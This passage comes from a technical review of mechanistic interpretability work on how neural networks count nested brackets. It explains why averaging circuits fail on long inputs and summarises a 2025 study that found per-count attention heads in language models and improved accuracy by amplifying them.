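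A simplified calculation shows why length causes this mistake. Suppose each `[` adds 1 to the total and every other token adds 0. A nested list with two opening brackets in 40 tokens has an average of 2/40, or 0.05. A flat list with one opening bracket in 20 tokens has the same average, so no fixed threshold can separate the two.

The parenthesis classifier should be less vulnerable to this problem because its two tests check only whether a proportion is above, below or equal to 0.5, which does not depend on the length of the stretch. But the margin shrinks as the stretch gets longer, so small errors are more likely to hide a failure in a long one.

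The attacks on Python models succeeded, so it is more reasonable to expect mistakes on long strings with a single narrow failure. Their success also shows that researchers can predict an averaging circuit's mistakes from an account of how it works. Chan and colleagues do not report trying this.

### Language models with many unreliable counters

*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) tested seven larger language models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each prompt ended with a number inside one to four nested function calls, and the model had to choose a single token containing the right number of closing parentheses. All seven models scored 100% when the answer was one or two parentheses. Most did poorly at three and four, and all the GPT-2 models, of which there were four, scored 0% when the answer was four.

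The researchers measured which of the four tokens each attention head and MLP neuron favoured. Most components that did well on one number of parentheses did poorly on the others. In CodeLlama-7b, 27 of the 1,024 heads were at least 70% accurate for exactly one number, and only one head reached that level for all four. This head was almost always right, but the full model averaged 96% because less reliable components sometimes outweighed it.

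Rai and colleagues then multiplied the outputs of the most reliable heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. In GPT-2 XL, strengthening ten heads raised accuracy from 0% to about 100% on both three and four parentheses. Strengthening up to 60 heads brought every model close to 100% on all four tasks, except GPT-2 Small on four parentheses. Improving the answers by changing the heads is stronger evidence than a correlation between a head's output and the right answer. The researchers caution that their synthetic prompts may exaggerate the method's effectiveness.

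In Pythia-6.9b, strengthening either of two separate sets of four heads was enough to reach about 100%. A model like this may have no single bracket-counting circuit. An explanation that named only one of the sets could be correct about those heads but omit the other, equally effective set.

The parenthesis classifier has only six heads, so it has much less room for duplicate methods, but heads 1.0 and 2.0 both seem to carry the count result, and head 2.0 also responds to some horizon failures. Rai and colleagues' findings make it seem less likely that such overlap is peculiar to one small network. The findings provide little evidence for or against the two-test algorithm, because the prompts contained no closing parentheses before the answer. The models had to count unclosed calls but never had to detect a parenthesis that closed too early.
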